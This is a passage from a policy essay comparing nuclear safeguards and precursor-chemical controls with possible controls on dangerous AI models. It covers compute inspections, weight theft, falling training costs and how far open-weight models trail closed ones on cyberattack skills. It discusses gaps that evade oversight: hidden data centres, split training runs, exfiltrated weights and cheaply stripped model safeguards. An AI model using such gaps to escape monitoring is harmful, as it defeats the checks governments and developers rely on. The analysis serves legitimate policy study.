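The opposite approach is to share with hardly anyone. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described a strategy that would use export controls and licenses to limit advanced AI to a small club of American allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. It would leave out countries such as India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The club would have fewer places to secure, but the excluded countries would not have promised any restraint. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union belonged to the same suppliers' group, so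 a country that rejected their conditions had few other suppliers. A club without China would leave buyers with a major alternative.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China began talking seriously about AI in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's December article *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

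US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in its November report *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

None of this yet trades access for restraint. Neither government has publicly accepted a limit on what its companies may build, publish or sell, and a rule about military decisions wouldn't affect a criminal with a downloaded model. The incident channel, which resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, could help if a small group's AI-assisted attack looked like the other government's work.

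The nuclear precedent is modestly encouraging. The hotline came five years before the NPT, and the superpowers worked together on the treaty because both wanted fewer nuclear states. The United States and China may have a similar interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. Robichaud thinks weak early rules are no reason to despair, since the nuclear ones took about thirty years and several shocks to strengthen, but there may not be that much time with AI. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert then on OpenAI's board, noted that major treaties often follow catastrophes and asked CyberScoop whether we could skip that step.

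### Reaching individuals through states

Most of the nuclear bargain affects a would-be terrorist only indirectly.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it does about an individual attacker |
|---|---|---|
| NPT and safeguards | Governments that have joined | Leaves fewer places to steal or buy material |
| Guarantees and sanctions | Governments | Nothing directly |
| Supplier controls | Exporting governments and, through their laws, companies | Makes equipment harder to buy |
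| Resolution 1540 | All governments, which must pass laws for everyone else | Makes preparation a crime where the state enforces the law |
| Terms of use for a hosted AI model | Each customer | Blocks requests and bans users, until the weights leak |

Indirect protection can still be strong when few states hold the capability. Suppose each government with the weights of a dangerous model has a 98 percent chance of keeping them from leaking in a given year. The chance that all of them succeed is about 90 percent with five such governments, but only 2 percent with 193.

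An AI version of Resolution 1540 would make sense mainly as an addition to limits on who holds the weights. It could oblige every government to punish the theft of dangerous models, require companies to secure the ones they have, and make chemical and DNA suppliers check their customers. The existing resolution already covers someone who uses AI to make a biological weapon, because it forbids the weapon regardless of the method. It doesn't cover cyberattacks, or the possession of a model that could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A new rule would need to define which models are dangerous, and governments would have to update that definition as ordinary models improved.

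Countries would also enforce it unevenly. Khan's associates manufactured in one country and shipped through another because export laws there were weak. Someone distributing a model could choose a lenient country more easily, because they would have no machinery to move.

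## Detecting violations in time

The promises in the nuclear bargain depend on someone noticing when a country breaks them. IAEA inspectors try to detect the diversion of enough material for one bomb, soon enough for other governments to act, because they can't follow every gram of uranium.

The amount of nuclear material that matters to inspectors is a "significant quantity", the IAEA Safeguards Glossary's planning figure for one bomb. It is larger than the amount that ends up in a bomb because it allows for losses during manufacture. How soon inspectors must notice that material is missing depends on the "conversion time", which is how long a country would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had already built and tested everything else.

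| Material diverted | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Inspectors aim to notice within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as an oxide or other compound | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

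The goals in the last column come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, which allows longer goals where the agency has found no sign of secret nuclear work. The monthly goal doesn't quite fit the conversion times, because a fully prepared country could take metal the day after an inspection and make bomb parts before the next one. It would still have to assemble the bomb, and the next inspection would probably expose the diversion.

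### From declaration to swab

Safeguards start with the country declaring what nuclear material it has and where, and giving the IAEA the design of each plant. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that even false reports are useful, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. For example, Syria, suspected of building a secret reactor, said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration.

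Inspectors then check the accounts of each plant much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

The difference between recorded and measured nuclear material is rarely zero, because measurements have errors and some material sticks inside pipes. At a plant that handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1 percent would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. A country could try to hide a slow diversion within that error. But the IAEA would accuse many honest operators if it treated every small discrepancy as suspicious, so it generally sets its statistical tests to give a false alarm only about 1 percent of the time.

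Seals and cameras reduce how much inspectors have to measure again. If a seal is intact and the camera shows that nobody opened the container, the last count is still valid. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. If they lose it, they have to measure again and may never learn what happened in between.

During a visit, inspectors count items, weigh them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice elsewhere, though they can make some visits unannounced. A cheating country might replace real fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another plant for the day. Inspectors counter borrowing by visiting several plants at once.

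Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and check it for particles of nuclear material (environmental sampling). In 1992, samples and measurements from North Korea indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, rather than once as it had declared. Detecting the violation did not stop North Korea, which refused a further inspection the next year and eventually built a bomb.

### How much a random sample can tell

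Inspectors rarely need to check every item. Suppose a country has tampered with 1 percent of the containers in a very large store. Each container that an inspector picks at random has a 99 percent chance of being untouched, so the chance of finding at least one bad container among 300 is

*1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95*

The IAEA commonly plans its samples for a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance of detection. If 1 percent of items have been altered, inspectors must check 23, 69 or 230 items, respectively, to reach those levels. The calculation assumes that inspectors recognize every altered item they measure. If they recognize only half of the altered items they measure, 300 checks give a 78 percent chance of detection.

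Sampling works best when each item holds little material. To get a significant quantity of uranium-235, which is 25 kilograms, a country has to empty ten containers if each holds 2.5 kilograms, but only one if each holds 25. If one container in a store of 1,000 has been emptied, inspectors who check 300 have a 30 percent chance of finding it. A country can also take a little from many containers, which leaves more evidence but makes each loss harder to measure.

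None of this helps with a site the country has not declared. Inspectors draw their sample from the declared list, so they have no chance of picking an item at a secret plant, however many items they check.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq, a party to the NPT, exploited this weakness in the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research center and found the declared reactor fuel in order. But they had access only to agreed points, and Iraq was secretly working on enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at undeclared sites. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and then largely abandoned.

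Iraq also planned to exploit the time between inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting and make a bomb before the agency could react. The Gulf War interrupted the work in January 1991, and inspectors uncovered the wider program that year.

Until then, the IAEA had mostly checked whether a country's declaration was correct. After Iraq, it also tried to check whether the declaration was complete. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) conclude that the changes after 1991 were the most significant in the history of safeguards and altered how inspectors thought about their job. A reform program that began in 1993 led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that countries can add to their existing safeguards. It requires them to report related activities, such as uranium mining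 and centrifuge manufacture, and lets inspectors visit places where the country has declared no nuclear material. The IAEA still has to know where to look, and it relies partly on satellite images and tips from national intelligence agencies to find out.

In 2024, 137 countries had both full safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. Even the stronger conclusion means only that the agency evaluated all the information it had and found no sign of a secret program.

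Baker found no known major failure of safeguards under an Additional Protocol, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared sites. But the protocol is voluntary, so a government planning to cheat can decline it. Any undiscovered program would also be missing from the record.

### What inspectors know about Iran

Iran used to be among the most heavily inspected countries. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* describes hundreds of inspections a year, taking more than 1,000 person-days. But Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed monitoring equipment installed under its 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) said it could not restore its continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges. Since the attacks of June 2025, inspectors have also lost track of Iran's enriched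 uranium.

The IAEA's June report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), lists 22 declared nuclear facilities and one smaller location. During the reporting period, inspectors had access only to the Bushehr power plant. They returned there in September, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

| Question | What inspectors could establish in 2026 |
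|---|---|
| How much uranium enriched to 60 percent did Iran have before the 2025 attacks? | 440.9 kg, of which they had verified 432.9 kg and estimated the rest |
| How much does it have now, and where? | Unknown |
| Is Iran enriching uranium? | They can't verify it either way |
| How many centrifuges does it have? | Unknown |
| Did the attacks damage known sites? | Often yes, from satellite images |
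| Is the fuel at Bushehr in peaceful use? | They can still inspect it |

Satellite images showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

Inspectors know even less about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. They planned to visit on June 13, but the bombing began that morning. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

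Inspectors should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month, but by mid-November 2026 they had not checked Iran's for 17 months. Most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent is in a gaseous compound. The IAEA assumes a fully prepared country could turn this compound into bomb parts in one to three weeks. Iran may need much longer because attacks damaged its known conversion plants, but inspectors can't tell how much longer without access.

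Iran says that inspections can't return to normal while the United States threatens its nuclear sites, and that it will resume meeting its obligations when conditions permit. It also worries that confidential information will leak, and has complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its program. The Soviet Union had a similar concern in 1946, that inspections would show an enemy where to bomb. At an IAEA meeting in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

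Refusing access is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that Iran has diverted anything. As Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) points out, without access governments have to rely on their own intelligence estimates, and negotiators have no agreed facts to start from.

### What inspectors could check in AI

Baker compared these systems with possible rules for training AI models on thousands of specialized chips. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no harder than those nuclear inspectors had managed. Governments already disclose where their nuclear power plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they based their missiles, so disclosing data centers should be possible. He roughly calculated that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than that of nuclear safeguards.

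Engineers would have to do substantial work to prepare, including developing ways to check how chips are used without exposing a company's data and software. Baker also recommends starting with limited inspections that governments could expand, because every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one.

In a technical approach that Baker draws on, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposes that each chip occasionally record a snapshot of the model it is working on, and that the developer keep records of its training runs. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that the records explained the snapshots. If 1 percent of the chips in a very large data center had worked on a secret model, inspectors who examined 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, as with the uranium containers. The chips would have to resist tampering, and a hidden data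 center would be outside the sample, as Iraq's secret buildings were.

The records would matter most for short training runs. At the chip speed that Sastry and colleagues assumed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 39 days on 100,000 chips, so monthly visits would catch it in progress. Training a biological model at the 2023 order's lower threshold takes a thousandth as much computing, or about four days on 1,000 chips, and could start and finish between visits.

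| What an agreement might limit | How inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where advanced chips are | Sales records, serial numbers, visits, location signals | Smuggled or unregistered chips |
| Large training runs | Power use, chip records, developers' records | Runs split up or disguised as other work |
| What a data center is used for | Records of its workloads, network traffic, visits | Harmful requests among millions of ordinary ones |
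| Copies of a model's weights | Security audits where the developer keeps them | Any copy elsewhere |
| A small model on a private computer | Almost nothing short of searching the computer | Nearly everything |

Training is getting harder to tell apart from ordinary use. Developers now do much of their training by having a model generate many answers and rewarding the good ones. While the model generates answers, the chips do much the same work as when they serve customers. An agreement that capped only training would therefore need inspectors to check what the chips were doing as well as how much power they used.

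Material accounting doesn't work for a copied file, because nothing goes missing. A one-terabyte model fits on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it in about 13 minutes. Even if inspectors confirmed that a company guards its weights well, they could never rule out another copy.

### What AI negotiators can learn from nuclear treaties

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda and James McKeon write that people who borrow from nuclear history often mix up two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks that civilian nuclear programs remain civilian. Arms control treaties let rivals check each other's compliance with agreed limits, and each treaty has its own methods. For AI, the IAEA's approach would suit checks on how companies use their data centers, while a US–Chinese limit on training would look more like arms control.

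Panda expects politics to be a bigger obstacle than technology, as it was with nuclear weapons. He advises AI negotiators to define terms carefully, to do the technical work before a political opening appears, and to avoid planning only for the worst case. American and Soviet scientists did technical work of this kind in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later, both countries ratified 1970s treaties limiting underground tests.

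The warning about worst cases applies better to rival governments than to individual attackers. If a country with thousands of warheads hides a few more, the military balance hardly changes, so a treaty can tolerate some undetected cheating. But a single undetected copy of a dangerous model could supply any number of attackers.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders could verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release frontier AI. Developers are few and have large data centers, so they are easier to inspect than the people who might later obtain a copy of a model.

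### Breakout time for a model that already exists

Detection helps only if there is still time to respond. Breakout time is how long the holder of permitted technology would need to turn it into a weapon after deciding to do so, and containment needs

*time to detect + time to respond < breakout time*

If inspectors might take 30 days to notice a violation and governments another 90 to agree on a response, a breakout time under 120 days is too short. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium so that making enough material for one bomb would take about a year, up from two or three months before the deal.

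For an AI developer that has chips but no dangerous model, breakout time is roughly the length of the training run plus any preparation. That could be weeks or months for a frontier model, which gives inspectors a chance to detect the violation. Once the model exists, the developer's breakout time is close to zero, because its staff can already run the model without the filters that customers face. A thief would only need to load the weights onto some chips and remove the model's safeguards, which is cheap. Inspections could not be frequent enough to catch either the developer or the thief in time.

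The police may still have weeks or months to notice someone preparing a pathogen in a laboratory, but they may get no such warning of a cyberattack.

A company can more easily lengthen the time a thief needs to copy the weights. If a data center limited its outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than eleven days, and the company might notice the theft before the copying finished. The limit would also restrict how many customers the data center could serve, and it would not stop an employee from walking out with the weights on a drive.

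## Keeping control as the method gets cheaper

Inspection is easier when the dangerous work is done on a large scale, as the consultants of 1946 expected. By the 1960s, engineers had shown that an enrichment plant could be much smaller than those at Oak Ridge.

### From Oak Ridge to a school cafeteria

The wartime gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof, and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Twenty years later, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator, and enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The comparison comes from R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer and former adviser to the US State Department. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes his estimate that such a plant might cost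 as little as $20 million in 2014. The two plants aren't equivalent, because Oak Ridge was meant to supply an arsenal, but a secret program using the smaller plant would leave far less for inspectors to find.

The new plant used gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with formerly secret British and American government studies. He concluded that nearly every state could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or any material that exporters could control. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the study covered 21 programs and drew on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He also said that technology had once been a real barrier, but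 that this barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

Fourteen countries got centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert*, and Kemp thinks many or most developing countries could now do the same. The basic centrifuge had not changed, while ordinary industry had improved.

This kind of bomb still requires enriched uranium, as it did in 1945. But enrichment equipment is no longer scarce, and a small plant is hard to detect, so the choke point no longer passes two of the tests it once did. According to LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, the necessary information has also long been public.

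Kemp found one or two exceptions, Libya and possibly Iraq, whose governments seem to have been unable to run a research and development program. Money doesn't make up for this. Libya bought its equipment from Khan and still failed. Aum Shinrikyo's claimed $1.5 billion was 75 times the price of Kemp's plant, but it would not have made the cult any better at patient technical work. Kemp's finding is about states, and it doesn't show that any group with $20 million could enrich uranium.

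Kemp argues that if technology no longer stops most states from building a nuclear bomb, governments have to address the reasons states want one. He recommends reducing the threats that make states feel they need a bomb and strengthening the norm against it, so that a leader who seeks one is vilified rather than admired. He points out that most countries with centrifuges, such as Italy and Sweden, have not built weapons. These measures are aimed at governments and would do much less against Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

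### What supplier controls still delay

Nextgov reports that Kemp thinks export controls still slow the spread of better centrifuges and of other routes to a bomb, and he doesn't propose abolishing them. He also told MIT News that they can add to the problems of a government already struggling to manage its program.

Others give the controls more credit. Robichaud thinks they held up surprisingly well even against Khan. The political scientist Jacques Hymans found in his 2012 essay *Botching the Bomb* that nuclear weapons projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average to succeed. Of the ten begun since then, only three had succeeded, after about 17 years on average. The successful projects took longer even though the technology had become easier. Hymans mainly blames bad management in the newer programs, which is close to Kemp's explanation of Libya. But the later projects also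 faced tighter controls, so the averages can't separate the effects of management and controls.

Even if the controls only delay a program, they can be worth a lot, because a government that needs 17 years may lose interest, lose power or get caught first, as Libya did.

Governments can also discourage research that would make the method even cheaper. Bostrom would discourage laser enrichment, which uses precisely tuned lasers to single out one isotope and might allow plants even smaller and harder to spot than centrifuge plants. Enrichment is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity, so the world would lose little by forgoing a cheaper way to do it. US regulators nevertheless licensed a commercial laser enrichment plant in 2012. Governments could still hold back laser enrichment while a few companies are developing it, though it is far too late to hold back centrifuges.

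### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Training the best model in the world gets more expensive as the leading companies spend more, but training a model with some fixed capability, such as the skills of a competent hacker, gets cheaper every year. A government that wants to lead the field has to pay the rising price, while a terrorist needs only the fixed capability and can wait until it is affordable. A company could therefore keep its lead indefinitely even as every dangerous capability its models had a year earlier became widely available.

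Better algorithms account for much of the fall in cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 6 to 12 months, according to the online reference Longterm Wiki. Chips also improve. Suppose the computing power needed for a fixed capability halves every eight months, and the price of computing power halves every 30. The two rates add up:

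*1 / halving time = 1/8 + 1/30, so the halving time ≈ 6.3 months*

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can cut the cost further because the follower avoids much of the work of discovering how to produce those answers. American officials have accused several Chinese companies of distillation on a large scale. It doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so even if a developer keeps the weights perfectly secure, others can still copy some of the model's capability from the answers it sells.

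Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index. In its May 2026 data, Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, scored 147 after a training run of roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released six months later, scored 148 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 86 times less computing. Epoch calls its estimate of Grok 4's training computation speculative. xAI may also have used its computing power inefficiently, and Moonshot may have learned from other companies' models, so better algorithms don't necessarily explain the whole difference.

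The 2023 US order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have covered Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, which was trained with one-seventeenth of that number. To keep covering models with a given capability, a threshold has to fall as fast as the computing needed to reach that capability. If that amount halves every six months, then after five years a training run just over the threshold would need about 100 chips, down from 100,000. Inspectors who started with a few giant companies would have to monitor small firms and university laboratories, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

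### How long a high price lasts

If the cost of reproducing a capability halves at a steady rate, the time until it falls from C to someone's budget B is

*time = halving time × log₂(C / B)*

A cost must halve 13.3 times to fall from $100 million to $10,000. The table shows how long someone with a given budget would have to wait to afford a capability that initially costs $100 million.

| Budget | Halvings needed | Cost halves every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
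|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |
| $1 million | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| $100,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 years | 5.0 years | 2.5 years |
| $10,000 | 13.3 | 13.3 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |

Raising the price adds little delay because the formula contains a logarithm. If export controls tripled what a smuggler had to pay for computing power, they would add only 1.6 halvings, or about nine and a half months if each takes six months. Slowing the price decline adds a longer delay. Stretching the halving time from six months to nine would add 3.3 years to the wait for someone with $10,000. This is a reason to guard research ideas as well as chips and weights, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, although many researchers publish their improvements and others would find them independently.

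In 2024, Sastry and colleagues priced a training run at $520 million. If the cost halves every six months, the same capability would cost $20 million, the price of Kemp's centrifuge plant, after two years and four months. By comparison, the centrifuge took about two decades to replace Oak Ridge.

The assumption of steady halving is the weakest part of this calculation. Costs can't fall forever, and some skills may need a model of a certain size however good the algorithms get. The estimates of progress also come largely from standard tests, which may not reflect the cost of skills that are hard to test, such as planning a long attack. A cheaper model also doesn't lower the cost of a laboratory.

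All of these waits apply only if everyone has to train their own model. The wait ends at once if someone steals the weights and spreads them, or if a developer publishes an equivalent model. If the chance of either happening is 10 percent each year, the chance of getting through 6.6 years without one is only about 50 percent.

A company with a large budget and no malicious intent may publish a model that attackers can then use, so how soon they get a capability often depends on the publisher's budget rather than their own. If a company willing to publish can spend $25 million, it can afford a capability that now costs $100 million after the price halves twice, which takes one year. If it publishes the model then, an attacker with $10,000 gets it 5.6 years sooner than by waiting for the price to fall to $10,000.

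### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the closed model that an open-weight one matches and counting the months between their release dates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for cyberattack skills in July 2026. Its study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones for experts. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months earlier.

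AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on this result because it used fewer networks than tasks, and the networks had no active defenders. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its own measure the gap had narrowed.

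Other groups used different tests. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch's general index, on which the lag had grown slightly from an average of three months in October 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The most recent measurement of cyber skills is in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), which examined Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

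| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyberattack | 6–7 months |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. The lag also varies by model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. For misuse, though, the best open-weight model matters most, because an attacker can choose which one to download.

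Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the clearest case so far of a dangerous capability spreading. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish on its own. Less than six months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai itself had held back the model's weights for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights became public on August 28. By Z.ai's own figures, reported in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model slightly outscored the best closed models on a test of finding flaws but trailed them by a wider margin at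 exploiting flaws.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks people have exaggerated what this spread means. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he stands by his view that publishing Mythos in April would have sped up existing risks without creating a new kind of disaster, though he admits he is nervous about this after a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October. His best argument is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. An attacker who can break into a browser, for example, may still have to get the victim to visit a particular website. That is a good reason not to assume that harm begins as soon as a model is released, although the same models are getting better at the other steps too.

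### From rented chips to a home computer

A published model can be too large to run on an ordinary laptop. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to KIberblick, while a top gaming graphics card has 32. The seven cards needed to reach that total would cost up to $17,500 at 2025 prices, not counting the rest of the machine.

Most people would find it easier to rent, and renting is already cheap. AISI compared the cost of using two models on cyber tasks that both solved every time. A closed model from November 2025 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. With $10,000, an attacker could pay for 800 such tasks on the closed model and about 35,700 on DeepSeek. The comparison uses the developers' advertised prices, and tasks that both models always solve are presumably among the easier ones.

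Renting leaves one point of control, because the chips' owner can check who its customers are and cut them off. That control disappears once a capable enough model can run on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. According to Longterm Wiki, the lag was 6 or 7 months on three standard measures and 12 months on a fourth, which ranks models by users' preferences. On a test of graduate-level science questions, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG scored 74 percent in July 2025, about the same as OpenAI's best model of the previous December.

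Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer. The result is also for 2025 models. Osman (2026) forecasts in *The Desktop Frontier* that a model running on one gaming card will match GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, which is slower than Epoch's figure suggests. If that is right, a hacking capability that only closed models had in early 2026 would be available on a home computer by about the end of 2027, where no cloud provider or AI company could see how people used it.

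## Controlling materials and information that are already everywhere

Governments have tried for decades to control materials and information that almost anyone can get and a few people misuse, such as fertilizer, industrial chemicals, software and written instructions. A dangerous AI model that runs on a home computer would belong to the same category. Most of the earlier examples fail at least one of the tests for a choke point, usually because they aren't scarce, so they are a better guide than uranium to what controls on widely available AI could achieve.

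### Ingredients for homemade bombs

Terrorists can make explosives from chemicals that other people buy for farming, cleaning or hobbies. In 2013 the European Union adopted its first common rules on these "explosives precursors". For the more dangerous ones, each member state could ban sales to the public, require buyers to have a license, or have sellers register each sale. For the rest, sellers only had to report suspicious purchases.

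When the European Commission assessed these rules in 2018, it found fewer of the chemicals on the market, partly because some companies had stopped selling them. Some countries also reported far fewer police cases. In 2015, a German shop's report of a suspicious purchase helped police stop a planned attack on a bicycle race in Frankfurt. But in several cases terrorists had bought restricted chemicals legally, or at least without stealing them, and some countries received far fewer reports of suspicious purchases than others.

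The number of attacks isn't enough to judge whether the rules worked. They took effect in September 2014, and deaths from terrorist bombings in the EU rose sharply over the next two years. But the Islamic State was directing attacks in Europe during that time, and nobody knows how many bombings there would have been without the rules.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) replaced the earlier rules with stricter ones. According to EUbusiness, sellers must check who a buyer is and why they need a restricted chemical, and governments must check criminal records before issuing a license. Online marketplaces must also report suspicious sales. The regulation restricts two more chemicals, one common in fertilizer. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists 17 European countries that ban sales of restricted chemicals to the public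 and eight, including Sweden and the Netherlands, that license some of them.

The same page lists five cities or districts where terrorists used homemade explosives, from Paris in 2015 to Lyon in 2019, all before the new rules took effect in 2021. This is mildly encouraging, but the list isn't a full count, and the European Commission was still evaluating the regulation in late 2025. The Commission's February 2026 counter-terrorism plan notes that attackers have also turned to knives and vehicles, but doesn't link this to the chemical controls. If the controls did push some attackers from bombs to knives, they probably saved lives.

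### Ingredients for drugs

Drug makers are harder to stop than most bombers because they have money, experience and a reason to keep trying for years. A 1988 UN convention requires its members to prevent drug makers from diverting chemicals from legal trade. These chemicals, called drug precursors, are also used in medicines, perfumes, plastics and fertilizer, and the EU uses about 10.6 million tonnes of them legally each year.

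The controls apply mainly to companies that trade in the chemicals. About 4,000 had EU licenses or registrations in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025). Depending on the chemical, a company may have to guard its premises, keep records for three years, report suspicious orders and sell only to licensed or registered customers. Exporters may need a permit and have to notify the importing country in advance. By the Commission's estimates, the main recurring paperwork costs companies and authorities about €43 million a year. In a survey, as many companies called the burden acceptable as called it unnecessary.

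Drug makers responded by switching to unlisted chemical relatives of the listed substances. These "designer precursors" have no known legitimate use outside research. They first appeared around 2010, and by 2023 they made up about 90 percent of the most important precursors that European authorities seized. The EU can easily take a year to list a substance, and criminals can design a new one faster. In late 2013 the EU listed a substitute for one amphetamine ingredient, and seizures of the substitute soon fell sharply. Newer substitutes replaced it, and by the time the EU listed those in 2020, criminals were already preparing the next ones.

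The Commission's figures allow a rough estimate of how much gets through. Making the amphetamines and ecstasy that people in the EU consumed in 2022 would have taken between 197.5 and 378.5 tonnes of the main precursors. Authorities seized about 47.8 tonnes that year, so the share they intercepted was between

*47.8 / (47.8 + 378.5) ≈ 11 percent* and *47.8 / (47.8 + 197.5) ≈ 19 percent*

The true share was probably lower, because European laboratories also supply other parts of the world. Seizures don't measure the rules' full effect, because they leave out sales that companies refused. Still, containing a weapon that could kill millions may require stopping more than 99 percent of attempts, far more than drug controls stop.

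Companies could help more than they do. Sixteen member states received a total of 324 reports of suspicious transactions in 2023, and three of those states received about two-thirds of them. That same year, authorities made 1,900 seizures of older precursors diverted from legal trade.

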